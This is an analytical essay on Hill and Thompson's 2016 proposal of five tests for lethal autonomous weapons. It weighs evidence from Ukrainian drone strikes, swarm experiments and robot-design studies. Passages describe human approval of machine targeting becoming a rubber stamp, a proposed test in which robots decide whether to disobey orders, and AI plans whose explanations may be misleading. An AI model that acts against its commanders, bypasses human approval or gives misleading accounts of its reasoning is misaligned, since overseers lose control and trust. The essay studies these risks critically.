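# Andrew Hill and Gregg Thompson's "Five Giant Leaps for Robotkind" (2016): five tests for autonomous weapons

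## The essay, its authors and its argument

Hill and Thompson's *Five Giant Leaps for Robotkind* is a short essay on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human involvement. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security, published it on 28 December 2016. Hill and Thompson urged the United States to develop such weapons at a time when the secretary of defense was promising that people would always take part in decisions about force. They also proposed five tests to mark progress toward machines that fight better than human units.

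Both authors worked at the U.S. Army War College in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, where the Army sends senior officers to study strategy. Andrew Hill was an associate professor and directed the Carlisle Scholars Program. Colonel Gregg Thompson taught in the department of command, leadership and management, and had previously directed capability development at the Army's Maneuver Support Center of Excellence at Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri. "Capability development" is the Army's term for working out what equipment, training and organization future units will need. The essay reads like the work of people used to that question, since it contains almost nothing on how to build an intelligent machine and a good deal on what a military unit has to be able to do.

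### The terms

Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further human intervention, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. To engage a target is to attack it. A missile that searches an area and strikes whatever its software classes as an enemy radar is autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or groups of targets, that a person has selected, so a missile that steers itself onto an aircraft chosen by a pilot is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance.

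A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must approve each use of force before it happens. If the weapon can act without waiting for approval while a person watches and can step in, the human is on the loop. The American definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons with a human on the loop, even though a person supervises them.

Other countries may use these terms differently. International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the research arm of the U.S. Congress. Even inside the Pentagon, a weapon's classification can depend as much on what it is allowed to do as on what it is able to do. The law and policy site Just Security reports that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone." Much of the trouble with the 2016 argument is that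 it confuses whether a machine can act alone with whether anyone lets it.

### From a football program to a research agenda

The essay begins with the printed program for the Army-Navy football game of 29 November 1941. In it was a photograph of the battleship USS Arizona, captioned with the remark that, despite the claims of air enthusiasts, bombs had yet to sink a battleship. Eight days later Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor and sank the Arizona, killing 1,177 people (Stars and Stripes, 2021).

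Hill and Thompson used the story to argue more generally that military planners mistakenly treat the limits of what weapons can do as fixed. They quoted the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who wrote, "Impossible is usually defined by our theories, not given by nature." In their view, the limits reflect only what people currently understand, and they move when people learn more.

The essay's 2016 example of the same mistake was Ashton Carter, then secretary of defense. In *Secretary of Defense Speech*, delivered on 28 October at a Washington conference on military innovation, Carter (2016) promised that a person would "always" take part in decisions to use force, however much autonomy the Pentagon built into its weapons. He prefaced the promise with "I'll repeat yet again." A month earlier, Breaking Defense's *Killer Robots? 'Never,' Defense Secretary Carter Says* (2016) had reported his pledge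 that, when it came to applying force, there would "never be true autonomy."

Hill and Thompson conceded to Carter's side that machines in 2016 were not good enough at discrimination (telling lawful targets from friendly forces, civilians and hostages) to justify using lethal autonomous weapons, and that people's dread of killer robots was justifiable. They objected to the word "always." They argued that officials had turned a limit of the day's technology into a permanent rule that would hold back research. Presumably, an engineer who knows that a person will approve every shot has little reason to build a machine that can manage without one. Rivals who had made no such promise might then be the first to discover what the machines could do. Hill and Thompson wanted leaders to replace the blanket assurance with milestones, each marking a point at which robots would surpass forces built around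 people, and to direct research at reaching them.

### What Carter had promised

Carter's sentence is a poor example of the claim that lethal artificial intelligence is impossible, because it is a promise about conduct. A government can renounce poison gas without claiming that gas doesn't work. Hill and Thompson list technical limits, fear of killer robots and arguments from *jus in bello* (the law governing conduct in war) as three grounds on which people wrongly declare lethal artificial intelligence impossible as an effective capability. Only the technical limits bear on whether it would be effective, since the fear and the legal arguments are reasons to forgo it even if it works.

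Carter's own reason turned out to be of the second sort. In *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Carter (2022) recalled imagining the morning after an airstrike had killed bystanders, and having to tell the cameras that it was tragic but the machine did it. Carter thought that answer immoral, and better sensors would make it less frequent but no less immoral. Hill and Gerras (2024) later drew the distinction that the 2016 essay had blurred, writing of "a vast gulf" between saying that we should not do something and saying that we cannot.

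Carter had not ruled out research on autonomy either. In the 2016 speech, his promise comes right after a list of fields in which the Pentagon was pushing research, including robotics, autonomy and artificial intelligence. The 2022 account describes a refusal to "deploy or use" truly autonomous systems for lethal force. So the disagreement was narrower than the essay makes it look. The promise gave up the goal of a machine that kills without human approval, and Hill and Thompson wanted to restore that goal.

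By 2022 Carter was calling the phrase "man in the loop" "technically ignorant and utterly infeasible" as a requirement, because these machines are meant to work faster than people and often out of contact with them. Hill and Thompson give nearly the same reasons for wanting autonomy. Carter's alternative was to apply human judgment in designing the system, checking its data and reviewing its performance. If judgment exercised that far in advance counts as having a human in the decision, a robot team could clear a building without asking permission for each shot and still keep Carter's promise. Otherwise, the promise rules out the essay's first test. Hill and Thompson interpret the promise strictly, as requiring a human in the loop, and Carter's flat "never" in September 2016 gave them good reason to.

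### The battleship as evidence

The caption in the football program was wrong on the day of the game. In July 1921 American aircraft had sunk a captured German battleship, the Ostfriesland, with bombs alone in trials off Virginia. In September 1941, two months before the game, German dive-bombers sank the Soviet battleship Marat at its moorings near Leningrad. Stars and Stripes prints the caption with the word "American" inserted, and the Marat does not contradict that version. Whoever wrote the caption had missed some facts, which is different from the failing the essay describes, in which a mistaken theory keeps people from imagining what nature allows.

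The 1921 trials are a better precedent, though a less comfortable one. Captain A. W. Johnson, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet's air force during them, wrote in *The Naval Bombing Experiments* (1921) that the Navy already knew an airplane could sink any vessel by bombing it persistently. How much this would matter in a war remained open. The Ostfriesland lay at anchor with no crew to stop the leaks and no guns firing back, while the bombers came in low in good weather. The Iowa, an old American battleship, was a harder target, zigzagging slowly at sea. Aircraft dropped 80 dummy bombs at it from 4,000 feet and hit it twice, though Johnson estimated that 15 would have hit a ship with the Ostfriesland's outline. Naval officers quoted in the Press' *Bombs and Battleships* (1921) said that under war conditions the Ostfriesland would have survived practically uninjured.

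Johnson was equally impatient with the enthusiasts, some of whom believed that one large bomb on the deck would obliterate any ship. He judged that aircraft would not seriously menace ships more than 200 miles from shore until heavy bombers could fly from carriers. Twenty years later, planes from carriers sank the Arizona. Because Johnson had named the missing capability his view depended on, readers could tell when that view no longer applied.

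One wrong "impossible" shows that such judgments can fail, but gives no reason to think that a particular one will. People retell the cases where experts wrongly said "never" and forget the cases where they were right, and one would have to count both to know how far to trust such experts. The analogy therefore lends almost no support to the idea that lethal autonomy will work. It does support the more modest claim that a trial is more informative than an assurance when nobody knows what a machine can do, and the proposal for milestones needs only that claim. As the quarrel over the Ostfriesland shows, however, a trial run under easy conditions can leave both sides free to keep their earlier views.

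### What autonomy was for, and the five tests

Hill and Thompson valued autonomy mainly because it would let a military attempt things it otherwise could not, and the essay says little about saving soldiers' lives or money. Some decisions to shoot come and go faster than a person can give permission, so a machine that needs permission is useless for them. An enemy who jams radio links can paralyze a machine that depends on instructions, while human soldiers who lose contact can still organize themselves and fight. Machines might also find ways of fighting that would not occur to people, and Hill and Thompson expected robots to organize themselves around a military problem differently from humans. Near the end they went further, arguing that warfare is divided into land, sea, air and other domains only because human minds need to split up the work. A single artificial intelligence spread across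 many vehicles could perceive and act in every domain at once, though they proposed no test for this idea.

The essay calls each milestone a "leap" and defines it by a test:

1. In the hostage rescue test, a robotic team must free hostages faster, and with fewer mistakes, than the best human teams.
2. In the paratrooper test, robots scattered without communications must form working teams and achieve an objective together.
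3. In the B.A. Baracus test, named after the mechanic in the 1980s television series *The A-Team*, robots must modify or build equipment to get past a problem that nobody foresaw.
4. In the spontaneous doctrine test, a robotic force that is badly organized or equipped for its task must find a better way of fighting by trying things out.
5. In the disciplined initiative test, robots receive orders that do not suit the situation and must decide, out of contact with their commanders, whether to obey or do something else.

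After presenting the tests, Hill and Thompson discussed self-preservation. Good robots would be expensive, so they should avoid needless destruction, yet a military also needs units that will accept certain destruction when the mission warrants it. Hill and Thompson left open how to build a machine that balances these two needs.

### Tests, advice and predictions

The essay makes three kinds of statement, and judging whether each has held up requires different evidence.

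Each test describes a task that a machine either performs or fails, but Hill and Thompson set a pass mark only for hostage rescue, the speed and error rate of the best human teams. The paratrooper test requires "operationally effective teams" without defining "effective." They wrote that the Baracus challenge "can vary in sophistication," so it is unclear whether a robot that bolts a bracket onto another robot would pass. They gave no date for any of the five tests, so a machine's failure in 2026 would not refute anything in the essay, nor could a pass be judged early or late.

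Hill and Thompson advised American leaders to support the development of effective lethal autonomous weapons immediately, so that the United States would keep a military lead and enter any later arms control talks from a position of strength. This could be good advice even if no robot ever passes a test, for instance if the effort produced less ambitious but useful weapons, and it could be bad advice if robots pass all five, since success might set off the arms race that critics fear.

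"Five Giant Leaps for Robotkind" makes few predictions and hedges most of them. Hill and Thompson write that adversaries *may* discover the capability first, and that if the United States stands aside, others *will* take its place and *may* create the nightmarish world that people fear. Their statement that high-quality robotic systems "will not be cheap" is about as unqualified as their forecasts get. Their boldest prediction comes in passing, when they call lethal autonomy "a pending reality," a confident phrase given their warning a few paragraphs earlier about how poorly people judge the limits of the possible.

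Hill and Thompson also make claims about what an autonomous force *must* be able to do. They call the ability to improvise equipment, for example, crucial for fully autonomous military systems. The official definition of an autonomous weapon requires far less than the essay's tests do. A cheap munition that loiters over a road and attacks anything shaped like a tank selects and engages targets on its own. It could be militarily important and still fail all five tests.

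## Judging the first two tests: hostage rescue and fighting without communications

A robot in a dark apartment has to tell a captor holding a pistol from a hostage holding a phone, which is harder than attacking anything shaped like a tank. Hill and Thompson chose hostage rescue because rescuers must move quickly through confined spaces, with poor visibility, among people they must not shoot. They require robots to match the best human teams rather than be perfect, since those teams make mistakes too.

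### What a rescue trial would have to record

In a fair trial, human and robotic teams would enter the same buildings in random order, against the same role-players, without knowing the layout beforehand. Observers would record the time until the last hostage is safe, the number of hostages harmed, the number of captors missed and any shots at teammates. The count of harmed hostages should include those the captors kill, because a robot that hesitates in front of a gunman has made a mistake even if it never fires. The role-players should also try to win. Captors who know that a robot looks for weapons will hide theirs or put them in the hostages' hands, and a robot that has only faced cooperative role-players may do badly.

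Hill and Thompson did not say how to weigh the different mistakes against each other. Suppose that, for every 100 hostages and 100 captors, human teams harm two hostages and miss two captors, while robots harm one hostage and miss five captors. The robots make more mistakes overall but fewer of the worst kind. Whether they pass depends on how many missed captors are as bad as one harmed hostage. The organizers would have to set that number before the trial, because afterwards each side could pick the one that suited it.

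Speed raises a similar difficulty. As Hill and Thompson worded the test, robots would fail if they took a minute longer than the best human team, even if they never harmed a hostage, although most hostages would presumably choose the robots. It is also unclear what equipment the human team may bring. If the team can send a small drone through the door first, the test gets harder for robots every time drones improve.

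### How many encounters it would take

Good teams rarely make mistakes, so a trial has to be large to show that one team makes fewer. As an illustration, call each moment when a rescuer must decide whether to shoot a particular person an encounter, and suppose that people err in 2% of encounters and robots in 1%. The usual approximation for the number of encounters needed on each side is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300.

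The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, so if the teams were equally good, the trial would wrongly show a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, so the trial would detect the real difference four times in five. With 2,300 encounters each, the people would make about 46 mistakes and the robots about 23.

At five encounters per rescue, that comes to 460 rescues for each side. This figure is optimistic because the formula treats encounters as independent, when those in one building share the same bad lighting and the same tired team. A correlation of only 0.1 between encounters in the same rescue would raise the requirement by 40%, to roughly 650 rescues. The robots may also all run the same software. If it misidentifies a crutch as a rifle, it may do so in every building, and repeating the same few scenarios would never reveal the fault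 unless one of them contained a crutch.

Harder scenarios would reduce the number of encounters the trial needs. If people erred 10% of the time and robots 5%, about 430 encounters per side would be enough, though the result would apply only to hard scenarios. A demonstration video would prove very little, because a team with a 2% error rate would get through ten rescues of five encounters each without a mistake more than a third of the time.

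No trial comparing robots with human rescue teams is widely known, and a unit that ran one would have good reasons to keep the result secret. The public evidence on whether machines can choose whom to attack comes mostly from drones in Ukraine, whose task is different and in some ways easier.

### Whether a person could approve each shot

Hill and Thompson assumed that a robot in a rescue has no time to ask permission to shoot. Human rescuers do not ask either. An officer approves the raid, and the rescuers who go in decide whom to shoot. A robot in this test would therefore have roughly the discretion that a sergeant already has, though people may well object to a machine having it.

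The speed of a rescue does not by itself rule out human approval. Someone watching through a robot's camera needs about as long to recognize a pistol as someone standing in the room, plus the delay on the link. Robots would lose time at each encounter but might make it up elsewhere, for instance by entering through several windows at once. However, eight robots in eight rooms may need eight decisions in the same second, which would take eight attentive people and a link that the captors cannot jam. Robots with human approvers might still beat the best human teams, but only a trial could show whether they do. Rescue is also about the most favorable case for autonomy that Hill and Thompson could have picked, since an attack on a target such as a bridge can wait for a person to decide.

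Hill returned to the question in 2024 with Stephen Gerras, a professor of behavioral science at the War College. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, they argued that a person who must approve a machine's decisions at high speed will stop controlling them. The title refers to an episode of the sitcom *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and a friend wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they can't wrap every chocolate, so they eat some and hide others in their clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

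In Hill and Gerras's version, sensors and autonomous weapons multiply the decisions until a backlog forms. Officers cannot get more time, their colleagues are too busy to help, and giving up goes against military culture, so they improvise. Some will bundle many small recommendations into one approval, which puts them on the loop rather than in it, although everyone still calls them "in the loop." Others will accept whatever the machine recommends. Others will change its settings without permission, by marking urgent decisions as routine, extending deadlines, asking for summaries instead of details, or letting the machine handle more cases alone. Because the system's parts are closely interdependent, one officer's shortcut can cause failures in distant parts of it. Hill and Gerras concluded that machines making lethal decisions without human intervention are "probably inevitable."

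This argument rests on reasoning and analogy. Hill and Gerras report no trial in which officers had to judge targets at increasing speed. Their closest evidence is testimony about Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One user recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." That supports the prediction about deference. But another officer described the pressure as a queue, with 36,000 more targets waiting. Commanders could have slowed the pace of that queue, which they can't do when a target will disappear in seconds. The testimony therefore suggests that human approval can become empty even when there is time to think, which is more troubling than what Hill and Gerras needed to show. It does not suggest that the machine would choose better without human approval.

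A rescue trial could test both arguments by including a third group, robots that need a person's approval for each shot. The organizers could plant wrong recommendations, vary the pace and count how many errors the approvers caught. Catching most of them at the speed of a real rescue would show that Hill and Thompson's premise is wrong, while catching almost none would show that requiring approval adds little protection.

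### Homing on a target and choosing one

In the paratrooper test, robots have no human available to approve their decisions. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, American paratroopers landed scattered over a wide area, out of touch with their commanders, and improvised units with whoever was nearby. Hill and Thompson wanted robots that could do the same, and complained that Pentagon policy forbade even developing weapons that choose targets after losing contact. They expected the robots to communicate with one another, so the test rules out calls to headquarters but probably allows short-range signals between machines.

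News reports about autonomous drones often conflate three abilities that a judge of this test has to separate. The first is homing in on a target that a person chose, even after the radio link fails. The second is choosing a target without a person. The third is organizing as a group, which means dividing up a job and dividing it again when some drones are lost. The paratroopers showed this third ability, and unarmed machines could have it too.

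Homing is the best established of these. Ukraine uses a drone called the Bumblebee, built by a venture backed by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. It can hit a target that a person has pointed it at even after heavy Russian jamming cuts off the pilot, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, a summary of New York Times reporting. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for jobs such as identifying a target.

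That same month, Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian drone that seemed to need no such help. The V2U is a propeller-driven drone with a 2.9-kilogram warhead. The agency said its key feature is the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (quoted in Hubina, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, 2025). Russia first used it in combat in February 2025, in the Sumy region. By mid-May it was launching as many as 30 to 50 a day, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist whose inspections of recovered drones are a main source for Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). When satellite navigation is jammed, the drone apparently navigates by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the terrain.

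Whether a person could take over is less clear. The drones that Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025 had a mobile-data router and a Ukrainian SIM card, which a pilot could use to fly them by hand. In April 2026, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported that Ukrainian analysis of intercepted V2Us had found none of the communication parts an operator would need. It concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. Both accounts could be right about different batches, since Russia has changed the design over time. But when a drone has a link, someone watching it dive cannot tell whether a person or the software picked the target. Nearly all the evidence also comes from Ukrainians, who have the wreckage and an obvious interest in how the world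 sees Russian weapons.

A strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is better documented. A Russian Molniya drone, which resembles a model airplane, hit a wall near a gas station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officers and drone experts told the New York Times that people had programmed the drone to fly to the gas station, where it picked its exact target, most likely propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, according to a summary of the investigation by the Russian news outlet Meduza (*NYT*, 2026). The drones had no antennas, so they had no control link to jam.

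The missing antennas rule out a pilot using radio, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The claim that this one chose its target therefore rests mainly on its code. Ukrainian officials say they examined the code and found a list of the kinds of objects the drone had learned to attack. Times reporters photographed the small Nvidia computers inside two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. This shows that the hardware was capable enough, but not what it did. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that the weapon was "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects."

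That description suggests that the drone's choice was narrow. People chose the gas station and the kind of object, and the software chose which object. Similarly, in a hostage rescue, an officer chooses the building and the team chooses whom to shoot. But recognizing a propane tank is much easier than recognizing a captor, and nothing in the Ukrainian account suggests that the drone checked for bystanders. The strike is evidence that a machine can act without permission, but because the drone missed its apparent target and killed three people, it gives no reason to think that a machine would make fewer mistakes than a person.

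Meduza reports that former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov described Ukrainian trials in Russian-annexed Crimea of systems that select targets independently, with no reported deaths. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, claims that in mid-2024 ten Ukrainian drones at the town of Chasiv Yar cut their own communications link, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them without a person choosing the targets. Kyiv has not confirmed his account, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). A developer has reasons to advertise such a success. But Kyiv's silence is weak evidence either way, because it officially fields no weapons of this kind and would have reasons to keep quiet about using them.

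Small Wars Journal also points out that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. That makes it hard to learn their error rate from combat, where nobody counts the people a drone correctly ignored. The practice is still uncommon. McAuliffe (September 2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that such drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them was plausible within a few years.

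### Forming a team

A successful strike by a group is poor evidence of teamwork. If seven drones ignore one another and each has a 30% chance of reaching the target, the chance that at least one gets there is 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%. A trial of the paratrooper test needs to either compare the group with the same number of machines acting separately or use a job that no machine can do alone.

American researchers were already working on teamwork among drones when Hill and Thompson wrote. In October 2016, two months before the essay appeared, three Navy jets released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake, California. The Pentagon announced in January 2017 that the drones had made decisions collectively and closed up their formation when members dropped out. The drones were unarmed, and people gave them their objectives; they did not choose targets. They also relied on constant communication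 with one another, and the announcement described no jamming.

CODE, a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, came closer to what Hill and Thompson had in mind. In tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, which DARPA had reported by 2019, up to six real aircraft worked with a larger number of simulated ones. A human commander set the objectives. With communications and satellite navigation denied, the aircraft then divided up the search and made mock attacks, including on targets that appeared without warning. Most of the aircraft, the air defenses and the attacks were simulated, and DARPA was describing its own program, but the aircraft had to organize themselves without a person directing them. The tests lacked the accidental scattering that made Normandy hard.

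DARPA's OFFSET program later tested swarms in mock city streets. Raytheon, which built one of the swarms, reported that a single person directed 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones in the final experiment, at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, in 2021. Because that person stayed connected and in charge, the result is better evidence of how many robots one soldier can supervise than of what the robots would do if they lost contact.

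The V2U is again the best candidate for teamwork in combat. Beskrestnov reported that in May 2025 seven of them attacked vehicles near a parcel depot in the village of Velykyi Burluk, while people were at a market nearby. Before diving, they formed a circle, apparently recognizing one another by colors painted on their wings. Assuming that the target was civilian and that the drones chose it, Long War Journal offers two explanations. Either the software could not tell military vehicles from civilian ones, or its programmers had set it to attack both because soldiers on both sides drive civilian cars. Only the first would be a failure of discrimination by the machine, since in the second case people would have made the decision.

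Flying in a circle falls far short of forming a team. Seven drones acting independently, each attacking the first vehicle it recognized, might have done as much damage, and Beskrestnov describes no division of labor. iHLS, a defense technology site, repeats another outlet's report that when one V2U is lost, the others adjust their maneuvers. The paratrooper test requires this kind of regrouping after losses, but the report is third-hand and describes no particular incident.

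Breaching an obstacle would make a better test because a force has to find mines, clear a lane and keep the enemy from shooting, all at once. In August 2026 the U.S. Army tried robots on this job at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in an experiment called Project Sandhills 2.0. It combined autonomous trucks, robotic breaching equipment, mine detectors and drone swarms, according to the Army's account, *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026). Soldiers planned the drones' routes and operated them, and a turret for shooting down enemy drones needed a person's authorization to fire. Oliverio doesn't mention jamming or any measured results.

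To turn that experiment into a paratrooper test, the Army would have to scatter the machines, cut their links to the soldiers, disable a few at random and see whether the rest could still open a lane. It has not announced such a trial. In July 2026 it chose four companies to build prototypes that can breach minefields under enemy fire while their operators stay out of sight. Oliverio reports that the Army plans to assess the unit in early 2027.

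## Judging the other three tests: improvised equipment, new tactics and justified disobedience

In the B.A. Baracus test, robots have to get past an obstacle that nobody equipped them for by altering themselves or other machines with materials at hand. The Army's breaching robots at Fort Bragg, by contrast, carried equipment that people had designed for minefields. Hill and Thompson cite the corvus, a grappling device that Roman crews used against Carthaginian ships they could not outmaneuver, and the "rhino" tank of 1944. Sherman tanks that tried to climb the hedgerows of Normandy reared up and exposed their thin undersides. An American sergeant, Curtis Culin, welded steel teeth to the front of one, which let the tank dig into the bank and push through.

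### Inventing a fix and making it

People had to think of the steel teeth and then cut and weld them, so robots should have to both invent and build a device to pass. The judges would need to keep the obstacle secret until the trial began, supply scrap instead of a kit, and confirm beforehand that the unmodified robots get stuck. Researchers have mostly studied inventing and handling objects separately, and machines are further along with inventing.

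The closest evidence on invention is *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It gave four AI agents a stock of about 3,000 toy-brick-style parts and asked them to design small robots that could cross obstacles such as a wall, a gap or a hanging rope. Each agent could try 30 designs in a simulator, and 30 more with a custom 3D-printed part if those failed. The agents passed 98% of the easy tasks, 70% of the middle ones and 48% of the hard ones. With the same number of trials, an automated search without an AI model's background knowledge passed none. It kept building wheeled and tracked vehicles, while the agents designed cable cars and robots with legs.

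The researchers then built the successful designs, and 66% crossed the real obstacle. Fifteen designs had passed in their original simulator, which was based on published data about the parts, but none crossed in 44 real attempts because tires slipped, joints pulled apart and gears came loose. An agent corrected the simulator using bench measurements and videos of the failures. Later, when agents watched their own robots fail and redesigned them, the share of easy and middle designs that worked rose from 73% to 93%. Culin's unit could learn from a stuck tank in much the same way. But people assembled every robot by hand, which took about 80 minutes for a typical design, and the parts were made to fit together.

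Other systems design tools instead of whole robots. In *VLMgineer*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) had an AI model invent tools and the motions for using them. In simulation, these tools did 24.3% better on average than tools designed by people. In *RobotSmith*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) raised simulated success from 2.8% without tools to 50% with them, then printed some of the tools and used them on a real robot. A robot that can print any shape doesn't have to work with scrap, but Hill and Thompson would probably allow a printer if the robots carried one, since they mention 3D printing as a reason to think the test less outlandish than it seems.

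Improvising with available objects is harder. In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to repurpose everyday objects in text-only tasks. The models could often name a plausible object, but their performance fell by more than 60% when they also had to identify the part of it that would work. The best models of late 2026 are newer, so the result may already be out of date.

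Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWits*, come closest to measuring inventing and handling side by side. Their simulated two-armed robot gets tasks such as picking up a bank card that lies flat on a table, where the solution is to slide it to the edge first. A planner built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was given the position of every object. It solved 60.8% of the tasks when the researchers assumed that each planned movement would succeed, but only 7.0% when a scripted controller carried out the movements. The much newer GPT-6 Astra, working from camera images and moving the arms itself, solved 35.0%. Its score fell to 27.7% when small changes blocked the obvious solution, for instance when a board that looked rigid turned out to be soft. This last result is more relevant to a test about unforeseen problems.

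Robots are quickly getting better at handling objects. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten household and industrial tasks for a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and never failed at playing a toy piano or fitting a part onto a cart. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that the same model averaged 41.2% over 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, against 19.6% for its predecessor two months earlier. It tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no AI had done in that test before. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that ranks robot-control software, reports that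 the company's index rose more than ninefold in three months but that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved. A robot that can't reliably load a dishwasher is unlikely to weld well, but at this pace that judgment, made in December 2026, may soon be out of date.

Robots can also rebuild their own bodies, at least when a person controls them. In *Robot metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025) made bar-shaped modules that stretch, shrink and join by magnets. Four-sided robots built from these modules replaced a dead bar with one they found. They also picked up a spare bar to use as a walking stick, which made them more than 66% faster on a slope. A human operator controlled the modules in every physical experiment, so people decided what to do and the robots did it, the reverse of the arrangement at MIT. Nobody has published a trial in which robots both worked out and physically carried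 out a solution to an obstacle they had not seen before.

### Finding new ways to fight

In the spontaneous doctrine test, a robotic force with the wrong organization or equipment for its task looks for a better way to fight. Hill and Thompson cite Vietnam, where American forces had early success massing infantry by helicopter. The North Vietnamese and Viet Cong then avoided open combat and returned to guerrilla tactics, so the Americans had to change again. A fair trial therefore needs an enemy that adapts. It also needs a comparison, such as an experienced human staff that commands the same badly equipped force for the same number of practice battles. Drones that redivide a search after losing a member would not pass, because they are reorganizing within a method that people gave them.

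Finding a better tactic by trial and error takes a lot of battles. Suppose that the usual tactic wins 40% of the time and a new one would win 60%. By the formula used earlier for hostage rescue, a force would have to fight about

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 95

battles with each tactic to tell them apart reliably. No enemy will hold still for 190 battles. Most of the experimenting would have to happen in simulation, and the tactics would be only as good as the simulator.

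Game-playing systems had good simulators because the game itself served as one. In March 2016, nine months before the essay appeared, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to experts until it proved decisive. AlphaZero later learned chess, shogi and Go within hours by playing against itself. The rules of these games never change, and both sides always start with the right pieces.

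DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020 were closer to war. A program by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated gun duels. It favored head-on shots, which pilots are forbidden to practice in training because of the danger of collision. Pilots already knew about such shots, so the program was using a forbidden tactic more than inventing a new one, but Hill and Thompson expected this kind of difference from machines. The program received exact information about its opponent's position, which a real enemy would try to hide.

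### Acting on a plan nobody understands

If a machine does find a better way to fight, its commanders may not be able to tell. In *Alien Oracles* (2025), Hill and Dustin Blair, an Army officer who runs fires at U.S. Army Cyber Command, argued that the more creative an AI's plan is, the less a commander will understand it. They compare the commander to General William Tecumseh Sherman in 1863, when Ulysses S. Grant proposed to cut his army loose from its supply lines and attack Vicksburg from the rear. Sherman expected disaster but obeyed, and the plan worked. Hill and Blair think asking the AI to explain itself would not help much, because it may give a comforting account that has little to do with how it reached the plan, and nobody could check the account in time.

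Hill and Blair propose checking the plans against each other instead. Artillery crews fire only when independently calculated solutions match, and a commander would similarly see a plan only after several separately developed AIs had converged on it. If the AIs disagreed, people would investigate. This is more practical than demanding explanations, and it would catch many careless errors. But agreement doesn't show that a plan is good if the systems make the same mistakes.

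Suppose three AIs judge whether plans are sound, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is wrong about once in 730 cases. But if half of each AI's errors come from a shared source, such as the same faulty intelligence, so that all three are wrong together 5% of the time, a unanimous verdict is wrong about once in 17 cases. Adding more AIs hardly helps. The 15 robot designs at MIT all passed in the same simulator and all failed in reality. War-planning AIs that had practiced in the same flawed wargame could likewise all agree on a wrong verdict.

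The artillery analogy also fails in two ways. A firing problem has one right answer, but a campaign may have several good plans, so sound systems could disagree. Artillery crews correcting their aim can see how far the shell landed from the target, whereas a disagreement between two AIs shows only how far apart their answers are. A worse problem for the paper's own argument is that if the most valuable plans are the ones that look strange, most of the other AIs probably won't come up with them either, so a rule that requires several systems to converge might have rejected Grant's plan.

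### What the wargames showed

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), two of Hill's colleagues at the War College, doubt that such plans are coming at all. Their reply to "Alien Oracles", in *AI Command and Staff*, draws on two exercises from July 2025, both using Donovan, a military system that ran GPT-4o. On 18 July, officers playing a Pacific wargame asked Donovan for a plan. The plan ignored resource limits, as the players realized half an hour into the game, but one still defended it, saying "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost. This is decent evidence that people defer to machines. A second AI, or ordinary software that adds up supplies, might have caught the error.

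In the exercise of 1 July, Army strategists in training had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, which the instructor thought they should have considered. From this, Wilcox and Metcalf draw the larger conclusion that such models reason only from past patterns, and so by design cannot produce the leaps that unprecedented situations require.

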